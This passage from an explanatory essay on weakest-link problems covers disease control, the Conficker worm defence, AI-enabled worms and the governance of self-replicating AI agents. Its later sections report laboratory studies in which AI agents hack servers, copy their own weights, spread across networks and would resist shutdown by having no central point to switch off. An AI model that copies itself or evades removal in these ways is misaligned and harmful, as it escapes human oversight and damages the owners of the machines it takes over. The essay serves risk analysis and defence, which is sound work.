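| It hides outbreaks or avoids finding them | Outside detection, help for those who report, and restraint over travel bans | Nothing enforces the restraint |

Using the wrong device can do harm. Excluding a country that cannot improve, for example, only makes it poorer. Many governments have more than one of these problems. Tanzania is poor, but it stopped publishing COVID-19 figures in 2020 because its president denied that the disease was a serious problem, and another laboratory would not have changed his position.

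A penalty for refusing inspection would avoid some of these difficulties. Even a very poor country can let evaluators in, so the penalty would not fall on countries that are simply unable to build good defences. Nor would it depend on whether a country had found an outbreak. The evaluators could also help donors distinguish countries that are unable to act from those that are unwilling. At present, external evaluation under the Regulations is voluntary, and a government that declines it loses very little.

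## Do computer worms pose the same problem?

Inspection and exclusion are aimed at governments because governments largely decide how well a country guards against disease. Governments have much less control over a country's computers. Millions of owners decide whether to install security updates, software companies decide whether to produce them, and the organisations that run the internet's naming system decide which web addresses work. The weakest of these actors determines everyone's level of protection for some parts of the defence against worms, but not others.

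### Who ends up setting the level

The economist Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied Hirshleifer's three rules to computer systems. Party i chooses an effort xᵢ, which costs it cᵢ per unit, and gains vᵢ if the system works. The chance that the system works, P(F), rises with F, which is the sum, the smallest or the largest of the efforts. Each party chooses its effort to maximise

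P(F)vᵢ − cᵢxᵢ

The outcome depends on each party's ratio of benefit to cost, v/c. If the system works with probability P(F) = 1 − e^(−F), each unit of effort helps less than the one before, and a party acting alone adds effort until the chance of failure has fallen to c/v. Suppose three firms share a network, each pays 1 per unit of effort, and a working network is worth 20, 10 and 2 to them.

| Rule | Who sets the level | Chance that the network works |
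|---|---|---|
| Sum of the efforts | The firm that gains 20 | 95% |
| Largest effort | Usually the firm that gains 20 | 95% |
| Smallest effort | The firm that gains 2 | 50% at best |

Under the sum rule, the keenest firm makes all the effort and the other two make none. Free riding is this extreme because each unit of effort costs the same. In the earlier example with two countries, each further unit cost more, so both contributed. The largest-effort rule can lead to a different outcome, although Varian treats the two rules as equivalent. If the second firm has already brought the chance to 90%, the first would have to supply all the effort needed for 95% itself to add just five points, so it does better to do nothing.

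A newcomer cannot make the network less reliable under the sum rule, but it can under the smallest-effort rule, because it may lower the lowest ratio. For example, a fourth firm that gained 1.25 would reduce the chance to 20%.

The best level for the three firms together is 91%. Varian shows that a court could get two parties to the best level with a negligence rule, which sets a standard of care and makes any party that falls short pay for the other's losses. The same rule would work for these three firms. The third would meet the standard even though doing so costs it more than it gains, so the others would not have to compensate it as they would under a treaty. Making parties pay whenever the system fails, however careful they have been, works less well, because a party that expects full compensation has no reason to take care itself.

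### Writing a patch and installing it

Writing a patch to fix a software flaw is a best-shot task, because the vendor does it once and every user can have the result. On 23 October 2008, Microsoft released a patch for a Windows flaw that let an attacker take control of a computer over a network. The Conficker worm, which used this flaw, appeared four weeks later. In January 2009, about 30% of Windows computers still lacked the patch, according to a security firm's estimate in The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review that the US Department of Homeland Security commissioned.

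Installing patches is a weaker-link task. A patch protects a computer from attacks on the flaw it fixes, however careless other owners are, much as a vaccine protects a person from a disease. But every infected computer goes on attacking others, and whoever controls it can use it to send spam or overload websites. Conficker's second version also spread through weak passwords and USB drives, so it could reach some patched computers.

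Patching alone would rarely make a worm die out. Suppose an infected computer would infect 500 others before somebody cleaned it, if none had the patch. The critical coverage is then 1 − 1/500, or 99.8%. A worm can also attack machines on other continents as easily as those nearby, so high coverage in one country does little to protect the unpatched machines there. On the evening Conficker began to spread, one research institute's monitoring system was recording about 3,000 attacking computers an hour, nearly all infected with older worms. By nine the next morning, it was recording 115,000 an hour.

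The gaps were in every country. The British, French and German armed forces all had infections, although all three countries have capable security services.

### A strict minimum among registries

A worm's author usually wants to send new instructions to the infected machines. Each day, every computer infected with Conficker generated the same list of 250 meaningless domain names and tried to connect to them. The author needed to register only one of these names to reach the machines, so defenders had to block all 250.

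The names came from five top-level domains at first and later from eight. These are the endings such as .com and .org. In March 2009 researchers found a new version that, from 1 April, would generate 50,000 names a day across 110 top-level domains (Microsoft, *The Story of Conficker, part 3*, 2009). Most of the new endings belonged to countries, and each has its own registry, the organisation that decides who may use a name.

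This meant the overall defence was only about as strong as that of the weakest jurisdiction. If each of 110 registries had a 99% chance of blocking all its names on a given day, the chance that all of them would succeed would be only 33%.

How much a failure would matter depended on its kind. Each machine tried only 500 of the 50,000 names a day, so a single missed name would reach about 1% of the machines, if they chose at random. A registry that blocked nothing would leave about 455 names open, and 99% of the machines would try at least one of those. The defence could therefore survive a few clerical errors in a day, but one country's refusal could have given the author access to almost the whole network. (With the earlier versions, one missed name was enough to reach every machine that was online.)

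### How the registries came to agree

Defenders had tried blocking domain names before. In late 2008 a security company registered the names used by a network of infected machines called Srizbi, but it could afford to continue for only about two weeks, and the criminals regained control. Conficker's opponents began the same way, with a few researchers paying for names themselves.

In February 2009 they formed the Conficker Working Group with Microsoft, several security firms and ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's naming system. ICANN waived its fees, which removed the cost that had ended the Srizbi effort. The three companies that ran the five original domain endings all joined, and China's registry also agreed to take part.

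ICANN staff contacted the country registries for the 110 endings one by one, giving each a list of the names it would have to block and a briefing on why it mattered. They had less than three weeks. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010) reports that some registries would not block names without a court order, and that some of ICANN's contact details were wrong or led to people without the authority to act. One registry accused ICANN of threatening it. According to The Rendon Group, the vast majority cooperated, but a few replied that their national rules didn't allow them to.

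Most registries seem to have been willing but unprepared. Ritchie (2009), reporting on a discussion among country registries that June, listed a lack of blocking mechanisms, available resources and policies. The ready-made lists were therefore the right kind of help. Registries also had their own reason to act, since one that did nothing could expect criminals to keep abusing its country ending. Fewer decisions were needed than there were country endings, because one company, Afilias, ran the technical side for about a dozen countries, including India, Honduras and Belize.

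This was a much easier weakest-link task than eradicating polio. Each country needed only some staff time and a database change, and no registry had to reach remote villages or persuade the public. Even so, the work nearly exhausted the volunteers who ran it.

### What the blocking achieved

The Rendon Group reports that all the names were blocked on 1 April and nothing happened. It is hard to see how every name could have been blocked when some registries had declined, unless the names were kept from the worm's author in some other way. But mistakes in March had already left a few names open, and nearly a million machines had received the new version.

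The new version could also pass updates directly from one infected machine to another, without using domain names. In April the author used this route to install a program that sold fake security software. Close to a million people bought it, according to *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015). So the registries kept the author from reaching the millions of machines that still had older versions, but could not keep the author from using the updated ones.

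The Rendon Group interviewed 15 members of the working group, and all but one considered the group at least a qualified success at preventing a major attack. They were judging their own work, and nobody knows what the worm's author intended. Some members thought a truly determined author would have found a gap. The attention alone may have discouraged a larger attack.

Piscitello concludes that blocking names does not scale. The worm's author multiplied the number of names by 200 by rewriting part of its code, while the defenders had to recruit about a hundred more organisations. Varian analyses this kind of contest, in which success depends on the defender's effort minus the attacker's. If effort is less of a burden for the defender than for the attacker, relative to what is at stake, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to keep the attacker from returning. If it is less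 of a burden for the attacker, the defender has to do everything it can and the attacks continue. In early 2009 the contest looked much more like the second case.

Nearly all the country registries agreed to continue until the end of 2009. Some later said they would stop blocking names for the newest version of the worm, because blocking took staff time and might not be legal. By then many of the group's members were also worn out, and they most often wished they had been told to prepare for a longer effort.

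### Six years of clean-up

Blocking the domain names that Conficker used did not remove the worm from infected machines. At the end of 2009, between five and thirteen million computers were still infected with its first two versions. The working group considered clean-up its greatest failure.

Asghari and colleagues measured what happened next in 62 countries, using records up to September 2014. The working group had directed the blocked names to its own servers, which logged each infected machine that tried to connect. The researchers counted the addresses logged each hour, because many internet providers change their customers' addresses daily and a count over a longer period would include the same machine several times.

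Infections peaked around the end of 2010 in most countries and then fell by a roughly constant percentage each year. The median was 37%. If these rates continued, it would take many years to remove 99% of the infections:

| Yearly decline | Years from the peak until 1% of infections remain |
|---|---|
| 23% (slow countries) | 18 |
| 37% (median) | 10 |
| 50% (fast countries) | 7 |

Conficker still infected nearly a million machines in 2014, six years after a patch was released and long after the worm's author had abandoned them. In many countries it disappeared more slowly than the old versions of Windows it infected, which suggests that its remaining victims replaced their computers less often than other people.

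Several governments and industries had set up national centres to help. Germany's centre, for example, told internet providers which of their customers had infected machines and offered those customers free removal tools and a telephone helpline. Asghari and colleagues compared countries that had such programmes, including Australia, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, with countries that did not. They found that the programmes had no visible effect on how fast infections grew, how high they peaked or how quickly they declined.

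With only about seven such countries, the comparison could have missed a modest benefit. German staff told the researchers that most of their country's work on Conficker came before the centre opened in 2010. Providers may also have ignored a worm that nobody controlled any more. If so, ignoring it was probably a mistake, because about 15% of the addresses infected with GameOver Zeus, a newer and more dangerous program, also appeared in the Conficker records (6% in a stricter, day-by-day comparison).

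Two other factors explained 78% of the differences in how high infections peaked, after allowing for how many people used vulnerable versions of Windows. Countries with a lot of unlicensed software had peaks about 5.5 times as high as countries with little. Countries with less developed computing and internet access had peaks about 2.2 times as high as more developed ones. People with unlicensed copies often turn off automatic updates because they fear an update will disable the software. Asghari and colleagues therefore recommend switching security updates on by default and giving them to everyone, including people who haven't paid. Microsoft already offered updates for many unlicensed copies in 2009, but that didn't help users who had turned updates off.

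Finland shows that a country can do better. Its national security centre, telephone regulator and main internet providers had worked together since 2005 on infection notices and cleanup, and its infection rates stayed low throughout.

### Updating machines from a distance

Vaccination requires each person to take part, but automatic updates let a software company patch computers without their owners having to do anything. One company's decision replaces the separate efforts of millions of people, which turns much of a weaker-link task into a best-shot one.

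Owners seem to install updates faster than they used to. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, Halstead and Righetti (2026) cite data from 2008 to 2014 in which half of users took around 100 days to install a patch. They think that 90% of users of popular software now do so within two weeks to three months, though they found little recent data. In 2021, when attackers were breaking into Microsoft Exchange email servers, owners patched more than 92% of the servers within 23 days.

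The remaining machines are hard to update. Some makers of cheap routers and cameras stop issuing updates after a few years, and hospitals and factories may put off updates because they can't risk a breakdown. That caution is reasonable. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, which shows that a best-shot defence can also fail on many machines at once.

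A patch doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside a computer, and governments have started removing intruders themselves. In April 2021 a US court allowed the FBI to delete hidden access points from hundreds of Exchange servers in the United States without asking the owners. In August 2023 the FBI took over the network behind Qakbot, a program that criminals used to deliver ransomware, and had infected computers download a file that uninstalled Qakbot. The network included about 700,000 computers, more than 200,000 of them in the United States, and the file also went to computers abroad.

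The closest parallel to Conficker is a version of the program PlugX that spreads through USB drives. Its operators had abandoned it, and in 2023 the French security company Sekoia took over the internet address that controlled it. Machines in about 170 countries were still connecting to that address. Sekoia could have sent them all a command to delete the program, but that would have meant changing other people's computers without legal authority, so it left the decision to each government. In January 2025 the US Justice Department announced that the FBI had removed PlugX from about 4,250 computers under court orders. By then, only about ten countries had agreed to a legal basis for taking part in Sekoia's removal operation. The removal did not clean infected USB drives, which could infect the computers again.

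Remote removal therefore makes the country the relevant unit again, because a court order in one country normally gives no authority in another. But if one country refuses, the others can still clean the machines within their own borders, so the result depends on the sum of countries' efforts and not strictly on the smallest.

Remote removal isn't always possible. Conficker accepted only instructions digitally signed by its author, so the working group could see the infected machines connecting but could not make them remove the worm. Mozi, a worm that infects routers and similar devices, received a kill command in 2023, yet a significant part of its network was still active nearly two years later.

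### A standard of care for manufacturers

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act is close to Varian's negligence rule, but it applies to manufacturers instead of owners. It covers nearly all hardware and software that connects to other devices or networks. Manufacturers must provide free security updates for as long as they expect people to use the product, normally at least five years. Where suitable, automatic security updates must be on by default, with an easy way to turn them off. If a manufacturer breaks the main rules, authorities can fine it up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and take its products off the market.

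The Act became law in December 2024 and takes effect in stages. Under its timetable, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited flaws since 11 September 2026, with a first warning due within 24 hours. The duties on design and updates start on 11 December 2027. Products on the market before then are exempt unless the manufacturer substantially changes them, so these duties mostly won't cover the oldest and worst-protected devices.

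The Act may help countries that have no such law. A company that sells the same router in Germany and Kenya has little reason to withhold from Kenya the updates it writes for Germany. The benefit will be smaller where people buy cheaper models not sold in Europe. The EU can close a valuable market to insecure products, while health officials have no similar leverage over a country with poor laboratories. The EU also doesn't have to judge whole countries, since it can exclude one badly made camera and admit another from the same place.

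### How AI could change the risk

Halstead and Righetti estimate how much AI could add to the danger from worms that wipe or encrypt data, such as WannaCry and NotPetya, which they think did about $1 billion and $10 billion of damage respectively in 2017. They leave out worms that can rewrite themselves after release, including any that an AI model directs. They think an attacker's main obstacle is finding a flaw in very widely used software that lets a worm spread without any action by users, and writing code to exploit it. They argue that many people would be willing to release such a worm, but very few can make one.

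They surveyed cybersecurity experts and forecasters with strong track records between July 2025 and January 2026, with only 17 to 21 people in each round. The respondents considered a hypothetical case in which AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to do this work within three months, using a model that anyone could download and that had no safeguards. These were the median answers for 2026:

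| | Experts | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage, with no further progress in AI | about 12% | 5% |
| The same chance in the hypothetical case | 41% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all such worms, with no further progress in AI | $15 billion | $10 billion |
| The same damage in the hypothetical case | $67 billion | $33 billion |

The increases are more informative than the totals. Halstead and Righetti themselves find the starting figures for total damage implausible because they are about ten times the historical average of $1 billion a year. In their own model of the first major attack, the extra damage is roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

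The median expert expected AI to reach this level in 2031, and the median forecaster in 2029. Both forecasts were made before April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model far better at exploiting software flaws than earlier ones. Halstead and Righetti say the dates now look conservative, and that a model as capable as Mythos might already meet their condition if it were openly released without safeguards.

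The reasoning is similar to that for accidental pathogen releases. The survey suggested that there are 10,000 to 100,000 moderately skilled hackers. If a quarter of 10,000 such hackers could make such a worm, and each had a one-in-10,000 chance of releasing one in a given year, the chance of at least one release that year would be 22%. Few countries could reduce that chance much by policing their own hackers, and the worm could reach vulnerable machines anywhere.

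AI also helps defenders find flaws and write patches, and in the long run they may gain more from it than attackers, since they can fix software before they sell it. But Halstead and Righetti expect AI to do less to speed up the installation of patches, so they think it will add the most danger in the weeks or months between a patch's release and its installation.

The survey also asked about giving selected defenders access to such a model four months before anyone could download it. The median respondents thought this would reduce the risk, but respondents disagreed widely about how much, and several doubted that four months was enough to deal with so many flaws at once. At the current speeds Halstead and Righetti estimate, four months would be long enough for most owners to install a patch if vendors had it ready within the first month. Owners of devices that no longer receive updates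 would gain nothing from the delay.

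## Would AI agents that copy themselves pose it too?

An ordinary worm follows instructions that its author wrote in advance. A replicating AI agent would use an AI model to work out how to get into each new machine, install a working copy there and leave that copy to do the same. GovAI's damage estimates leave out worms of this kind. As of early December 2026, there is no public report of one spreading outside a laboratory. But several research groups have built them there, and their experiments help show where the weakest contributor would matter.

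### From separate skills to whole copies

An AI model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers that its developer sets during training. Copying an agent usually means copying the weights, along with the software that runs the model and lets it operate a computer.

RepliBench, a set of tests that Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues published in 2025 at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), divides self-replication into four stages. An agent must obtain resources such as computing power, get a copy of its weights away from the developer, install it on another machine, and stay there for a long time. The five leading models tested could do many of the 86 tasks and were improving quickly, but they did not yet pose a credible threat. Completing separate tasks is also easier than completing the whole sequence. An agent that managed each of the four stages 70% of the time would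 get through all of them only 24% of the time.

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested whether AI models could copy themselves in an easier setting, where the models only had to reach a separate file system and didn't have to break into anything. They used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Two of these models made running copies of themselves in 50% and 90% of trials, according to *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, a critical review that also found statistical gaps in the work.

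### Breaking in first

The research organisation Palisade added the break-in. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, gave agents the address of a server with a deliberately flawed web application. An agent had to find the flaw, take control of the server, and install a model that could answer questions. The companies' most capable models improved very quickly at this:

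| Developer | Oldest model tested | Next | Newest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 (May 2025): 6% | Opus 4.5 (November 2025): 16% | Opus 4.6 (February 2026): 81% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 (August 2025): 0% | GPT-5.1 (November 2025): 0% | GPT-5.4 (March 2026): 33% |

These percentages exclude runs in which the model refused the task. GPT-5.4 refused 56% of the time. The models in the table could not copy themselves because their developers keep the weights private, so they installed an open-weight model instead.

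Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.6-27B copied itself in 33% of the runs it didn't refuse. It has 27 billion parameters and runs on a single graphics processor (GPU) that costs $1 to $2 an hour to rent. In one demonstration, the researchers started it on a machine in Canada and gave it no further help. It spread to the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, using a different flaw each time. This shows that copies can make further copies, but a single chain is little evidence of how often they would.

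Even a low success rate could allow an epidemic, because R also depends on how many machines a copy can try before somebody removes it. In Palisade's controlled tests of a larger Qwen model, the rate fell to 6% by the third machine in the chain. At 6%, a copy needs about 17 tries to keep R above one. Each successful replication took 30 to 60 minutes, so if failures take no longer, a copy could make 17 tries within a day. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle would be finding enough badly protected machines with a suitable GPU, but they did not test this.

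### A worm on 33 machines

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), a study led from the University of Toronto, tested how an agent would spread through a whole network. The team built a closed network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, office computers and smart devices, and released an agent into it 15 times, for seven days each time. On average, the agent copied itself to 20.4 machines, or 62% of the network. Fewer than half of its attempts to take over a machine succeeded, but other copies kept retrying the difficult machines.

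The agent used an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one GPU. Only five of the 33 machines were meant to have a GPU. Copies on the others sent their queries to a model running elsewhere, so even a camera could take part in the attack. In the main runs, that model ran on the researchers' own GPUs. In a separate test, a copy set up the model on a captured GPU machine in 22 of 32 attempts.

The worm spread more slowly than Conficker, taking about five days to reach half the network. Its growth was also roughly linear at first rather than exponential.

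### Television boxes

In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman, two researchers at Anthropic, asked whether AI agents could manage without data centres. Their paper, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (2026), found that a model with 9 billion parameters could get an AI model running on eight of nine types of hardware. They also split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 Android TV boxes costing about $55 each, according to *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026). The split model worked but produced only 0.39 tokens (pieces of words) a second, according to the Chinese news report *Claude团队又搞事* (华尔街见闻, 2026), so it would take about 43 minutes to write a 1,000-token plan.

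The researchers had set up the TV boxes themselves. To test spreading, they put a worm on one of eight simulated devices and told it to install a working model on all of them. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did so on all eight in four of five trials and on seven in the other. But the model it installed had only 8 billion parameters, so GLM-5.2 wasn't copying itself.

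Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to combine them. Zhou and Freeman project that such models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate, and that small agents able to copy their own weights may follow soon after. They expect the number of copies to double over days. They think such an agent would be hard to shut down because it would have no central point to switch off.

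### How far the tests resemble the real world

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that Anthropic's experiment was "engineered to succeed". As Nolan reports, Kurtzer pointed out that the researchers' own software launched the agents, that the agents had explicit instructions to spread, and that the target machines required no password.

The missing passwords are the most serious of these points because they mean the experiment tested installation but not breaking in. The Palisade and Toronto experiments did test breaking in, but only on machines with planted weaknesses and no active defences. Guan and colleagues say that even a basic division of the network into separate parts would have substantially limited their worm. Real networks also contain many machines that an agent this capable could not enter.

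The explicit instructions matter less, because a criminal could give the same ones. Air and colleagues report that AISI has seen no model try to copy itself spontaneously, even though measured ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. The lack of spontaneous attempts is reassuring about accidents but not about deliberate misuse.

Somebody might notice the traffic from an agent copying a large model, but other agents could spread with much less. One expert in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* considers it unfeasible for something as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos to copy itself, given the resources it needs. The larger Qwen model in Palisade's tests takes up about 119 gigabytes, and moving that much data out of a well-monitored office would probably raise an alarm. Copying a small model moves far less data, and Toronto's copies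 on machines without a GPU did not include a model at all. *Personality self-replicators* describes agents defined by text files of about 50 kilobytes, smaller than a typical photograph, which could spread without moving any weights because they use a model that somebody else runs.

The closest known case outside a laboratory is a malicious program called CLOSEDQUORUM. It queries DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Google's Gemini before choosing its next action, according to TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026). It depends on models that companies run and does not yet carry its own.

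### Which tasks depend on the weakest contributor?

The test applied earlier to health tasks gives different answers for different parts of the defence:

| Task | A weak contributor does nothing | A strong contributor doubles its effort | Closest rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not releasing a dangerous model | Anyone can download the model | Nothing changes | Minimum |
| Securing devices | Copies find more places to run | Copies find fewer places to run | Average, if copies spread at random |
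| Removing copies | Some copies survive indefinitely | Fewer copies survive elsewhere | Average or minimum, depending on how copies choose targets |
| Building defensive tools | Nothing changes | Better tools arrive sooner | Best-shot |

The risk from releases depends on the most capable model anyone has published. If three developers have a model that could run a dangerous worm and two keep the weights private, the third determines whether criminals can get one. A developer with no safety rules does little harm if its best model is weak. The weakest link is therefore whichever developer with a sufficiently capable model is most willing to publish it, and this may change whenever another developer catches up.

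Nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded, so it is too late to hold back the models in these experiments. Qwen and GLM are Chinese and the model on the TV boxes was Google's, so neither China nor the United States alone could have prevented all the releases. Holding back stronger models can still give people time to secure devices.

Assurance that others will hold back may not be enough to produce restraint. Suppose that publishing a model would earn its developer $100 million and lead to $2 billion of damage worldwide. If the developer bears 1% of the damage, or $20 million, it gains by publishing even when every rival holds back. A large country that bears 10% would lose $200 million and has reason to forbid the release. A small country that bears 1% does not. (This leaves out the benefits to users elsewhere, which might justify the release if they were large enough.)

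### If one device in five is never cleaned

Suppose that copies of an AI agent spread to new devices at random and that their number doubles every four days when nobody removes them. If owners clean four fifths of devices as soon as a copy arrives and never clean the rest, only one new copy in five survives. The number of copies then grows a fifth as fast, doubling every 20 days, until the devices that nobody cleans begin to run out.

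| Share of devices never cleaned | Doubling time | Time for 1,000 copies to become a million |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4 days | 40 days |
| One half | 8 days | 80 days |
| One fifth | 20 days | 200 days |
| One twentieth | 80 days | 2.2 years |
| One hundredth | 400 days | 11 years |

Careful owners can greatly delay the spread here, but they cannot stop it. Under a strict minimum rule, their efforts would make no difference to anyone else.

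The laggards also don't need to become as fast as everyone else. With a doubling time of four days, each copy makes about 0.173 new ones a day (the natural logarithm of 2, divided by 4). R is that rate times the average number of days a copy survives, so it is below one if the average is less than 5.8 days. If owners clean four fifths of devices immediately and the rest after 28 days on average, copies survive for an average of 5.6 days and die out.

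In the polio example, nine well-vaccinated countries could not make up for the tenth, because people mostly meet others nearby. Copies of an AI agent that spread to devices at random are as likely to reach a device in another country as one in their own. Fast cleaning in one place can therefore make up for slow cleaning elsewhere, but not for devices that nobody ever cleans, because copies survive on those indefinitely.

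If copies can learn which devices nobody cleans and attack only those, their number again doubles every four days until those devices are full. The careful four fifths then protect only themselves. To stop the spread, the other fifth would have to remove copies in under 5.8 days on average, so the minimum rule applies again.

Some evidence suggests that copies could learn to favour neglected devices. When small models in Anthropic's tests left notes for later copies, success at the setup task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. The Toronto copies shared stolen passwords and told new copies which targets remained. None of the experiments tested whether agents would learn to favour neglected devices, but this would be an obvious instruction for an attacker to give them.

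### Developers, device makers, hosts and countries

A developer that publishes a model's weights loses control over how people use it. Air and colleagues note that anyone with the weights can train the model to stop refusing harmful requests. A company that offers its model only over the internet can still cut off a customer's account.

The attacker doesn't have to pay for computing power either, because the worm runs on its victims' machines. According to Guan and colleagues, this reduces the attacker's cost for each further infection to zero. However, household devices provide only modest computing power. Anthropic's researchers estimated that a network of two million infected devices, the size of the earlier Kimwolf network, could run about 133,000 copies of a model, as 华尔街见闻 reports. The devices together would have about as much computing power as 40 Nvidia H100 chips, which an attacker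 could rent for roughly $2,400 to $3,800 a day at the prices Palisade gives. For a well-funded attacker, the main advantage of using household devices would be that no company could switch them off.

Machines with powerful GPUs matter more than their number suggests, because each can serve many copies on machines without such GPUs. Removing copies is therefore closer to a weighted sum, in which data centres carry the most weight. Data centre operators also have a good reason to look for intruders, because they can't rent out a GPU that an intruder is using. The owner of an infected TV box may lose only a little electricity and never notice.

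The TV box owner therefore has a very low stand-alone level of defence. Even a careful owner cannot install a security update that the manufacturer never issues, so the weak link is often the manufacturer rather than the owner. The EU's new duties on manufacturers address this problem. If agents can soon run on such devices, guarding the data centres will no longer be enough.

When agents use models run by outside companies, those companies become part of the defence. CLOSEDQUORUM uses four AI services, which belong to companies in China, France and the United States, and it can keep running if it loses one. Several of these companies would have to act to cut it off, much as many registries had to act to block Conficker's domain names.

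Countries affect all of these groups through their laws. Even a country with excellent cybersecurity could be the weak link if it lets a developer publish dangerous weights. A country could also be the weak link if it lets shops sell devices that never receive updates, or gives nobody the authority to clean infected machines.

### AI safety as a global public good

Blomquist and colleagues argue that a developer pays for safety while other people get most of the benefit. This fits the release of model weights well but fits device security less well, because the owner of a secured computer keeps much of the benefit. Defensive tools can also be club goods, since a security company can limit them to paying customers.

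Inventing a safety method may well be a single-best-effort problem, as AI Impacts classed it. But the method protects everybody only if every developer of a sufficiently capable model uses it and nobody can remove it, and safety methods can currently be removed from open-weight models. Adoption can therefore still be a weakest-link problem after the method is invented, as it is with a new vaccine.

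Not publishing dangerous weights is a form of what Barrett calls mutual restraint. This is compatible with the minimum rule, which describes how the developers' choices combine, while mutual restraint describes what each developer has to do. Barrett judges mutual restraint hard to enforce, which is a reason to expect more difficulty here than with the Conficker registries, most of which had little to gain by refusing to cooperate.

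### Where the comparison with disease fails

Viruses change by chance mutation, but an agent can deliberately switch methods when one fails. The Toronto researchers added three machines with flaws that became public only after the agent's model was trained. Given access to published information about the flaws, the agent took full control in 41 of 67 attempts. It also occasionally rewrote its own code to get past obstacles.

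This makes it harder to count how many devices are immune. Suppose that a device can have any of five weaknesses and that owners have fixed each one on 90% of devices, independently of the others. A worm written for one of the weaknesses can infect 10% of devices, while an agent that can use any of the five can infect 41%. A patch that would protect most devices from an ordinary worm may therefore protect far fewer from an agent.

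A person who recovers from measles is normally immune for life, but a cleaned device that still has the same weakness can be infected again within minutes. Unless the weakness is fixed, defenders have to keep removing copies for as long as any survive.

Defenders can use AI too. Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their agent so that organisations can find and fix weaknesses in their own networks. *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Cisco Talos, a security research group, has released CAIRN, a free tool for finding malicious programs that use AI. One group can build such a tool for everyone, and defenders have the advantage of full access to their own machines.

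But somebody still has to run the tools and fix what they find. An organisation with a security team could do this every night, and would gain a good deal even if nobody else did the same. A TV box in a living room has no security team, and a stranger's defensive agent would need legal authority to repair it, while an attacker's agent would act without permission.

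## Does a weakest-link problem require central authority?

Countries eradicated smallpox without an authority that had power over all of them, so a weakest-link problem does not always require one. Such an authority could repair other people's devices without seeking legal permission in each country, as defenders must now. Whether a more dangerous threat would require central authority depends largely on how many failures the world could survive.

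### The case for near-universal prevention

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Physicists could not have kept the secret for long, and some of the people who learned it would have destroyed cities. Bostrom's hypothesis is that technological progress will eventually make devastation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of humanity, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. Bostrom thinks it would be unreasonable to feel confident that the hypothesis is false, though he doesn't claim that it is true.

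The argument implies that states would need to stop almost every individual who tries to cause a catastrophe, and that some form of global governance would need to make every state do so. If one misuse of a pathogen could kill billions, Bostrom writes, it would be "unacceptable if even a single state fails" to monitor its citizens or find another method that works almost perfectly. He compares a state that refused in order to protect its citizens' privacy to a failed state that shelters pirates. As an example of such monitoring, he imagines everyone wearing cameras and microphones, with software alerting officers to suspicious behaviour. At $140 per person a year, this would cost less than 1% of world output.

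How reliable policing must be depends on how many people would try to release a deadly pathogen. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city if it were easy. If one in a million would also release a deadly pathogen, a country of 40 million would have 40 such people. Even if its police had a 99% chance of stopping each one, there would be a 33% chance that at least one succeeded, and perfect policing in every other country would not reduce that risk. But if the figure is one in a billion, the world has only eight such people, and a 99% chance of stopping each one leaves a risk of about 8%.

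*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a critique from an effective altruism forum, argues that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. That seems right, and presumably fewer people want to kill billions than want to destroy a city. Bostrom's case therefore looks much stronger for weapons that many people would use than for those that only a handful would.

Bostrom also accepts that a vulnerability ends once people can afford a defence that keeps the damage tolerable. Near-universal prevention is therefore necessary only if no such defence will arrive in time.

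### Protection that spreads without an authority

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, is more hopeful about defence. In *d/acc* (2025), he argues for speeding up technologies that help people protect themselves without giving more power to a central authority. (The "d" stands for "defensive", among other things, and "acc" for "acceleration".) Bostrom also favours developing protective technologies before dangerous ones, but doubts that this is enough where attackers keep the advantage.

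Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 in a city where most buildings filter their air and pocket devices detect the virus in a single breath. About 60% of people wear a mask when the device beeps and stay at home if they test positive. Nobody forces them to, but R falls below one and the pandemic disappears within two months.

Filtering and advice can together stop an epidemic from growing, but this is not guaranteed. Suppose each case would infect four people without defences, filtering halves this, and people who follow the advice pass on 85% fewer infections. If 60% of people follow it, R, the average number of people each case infects, is 4 × 0.5 × 0.49, or 0.98. If 55% do, R is just above one. In a country without filters, 60% would leave R at 1.96 and the epidemic would grow.

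The filtered countries would still avoid a large epidemic, just as well-vaccinated countries can while polio circulates elsewhere. So Buterin's approach doesn't need every country to reach the threshold, provided each country can reach it by itself. This would make the weakest country much less dangerous to others, but would do little for its own people. It would also fail against a threat that could get past the filters, or one that defenders had to remove everywhere.

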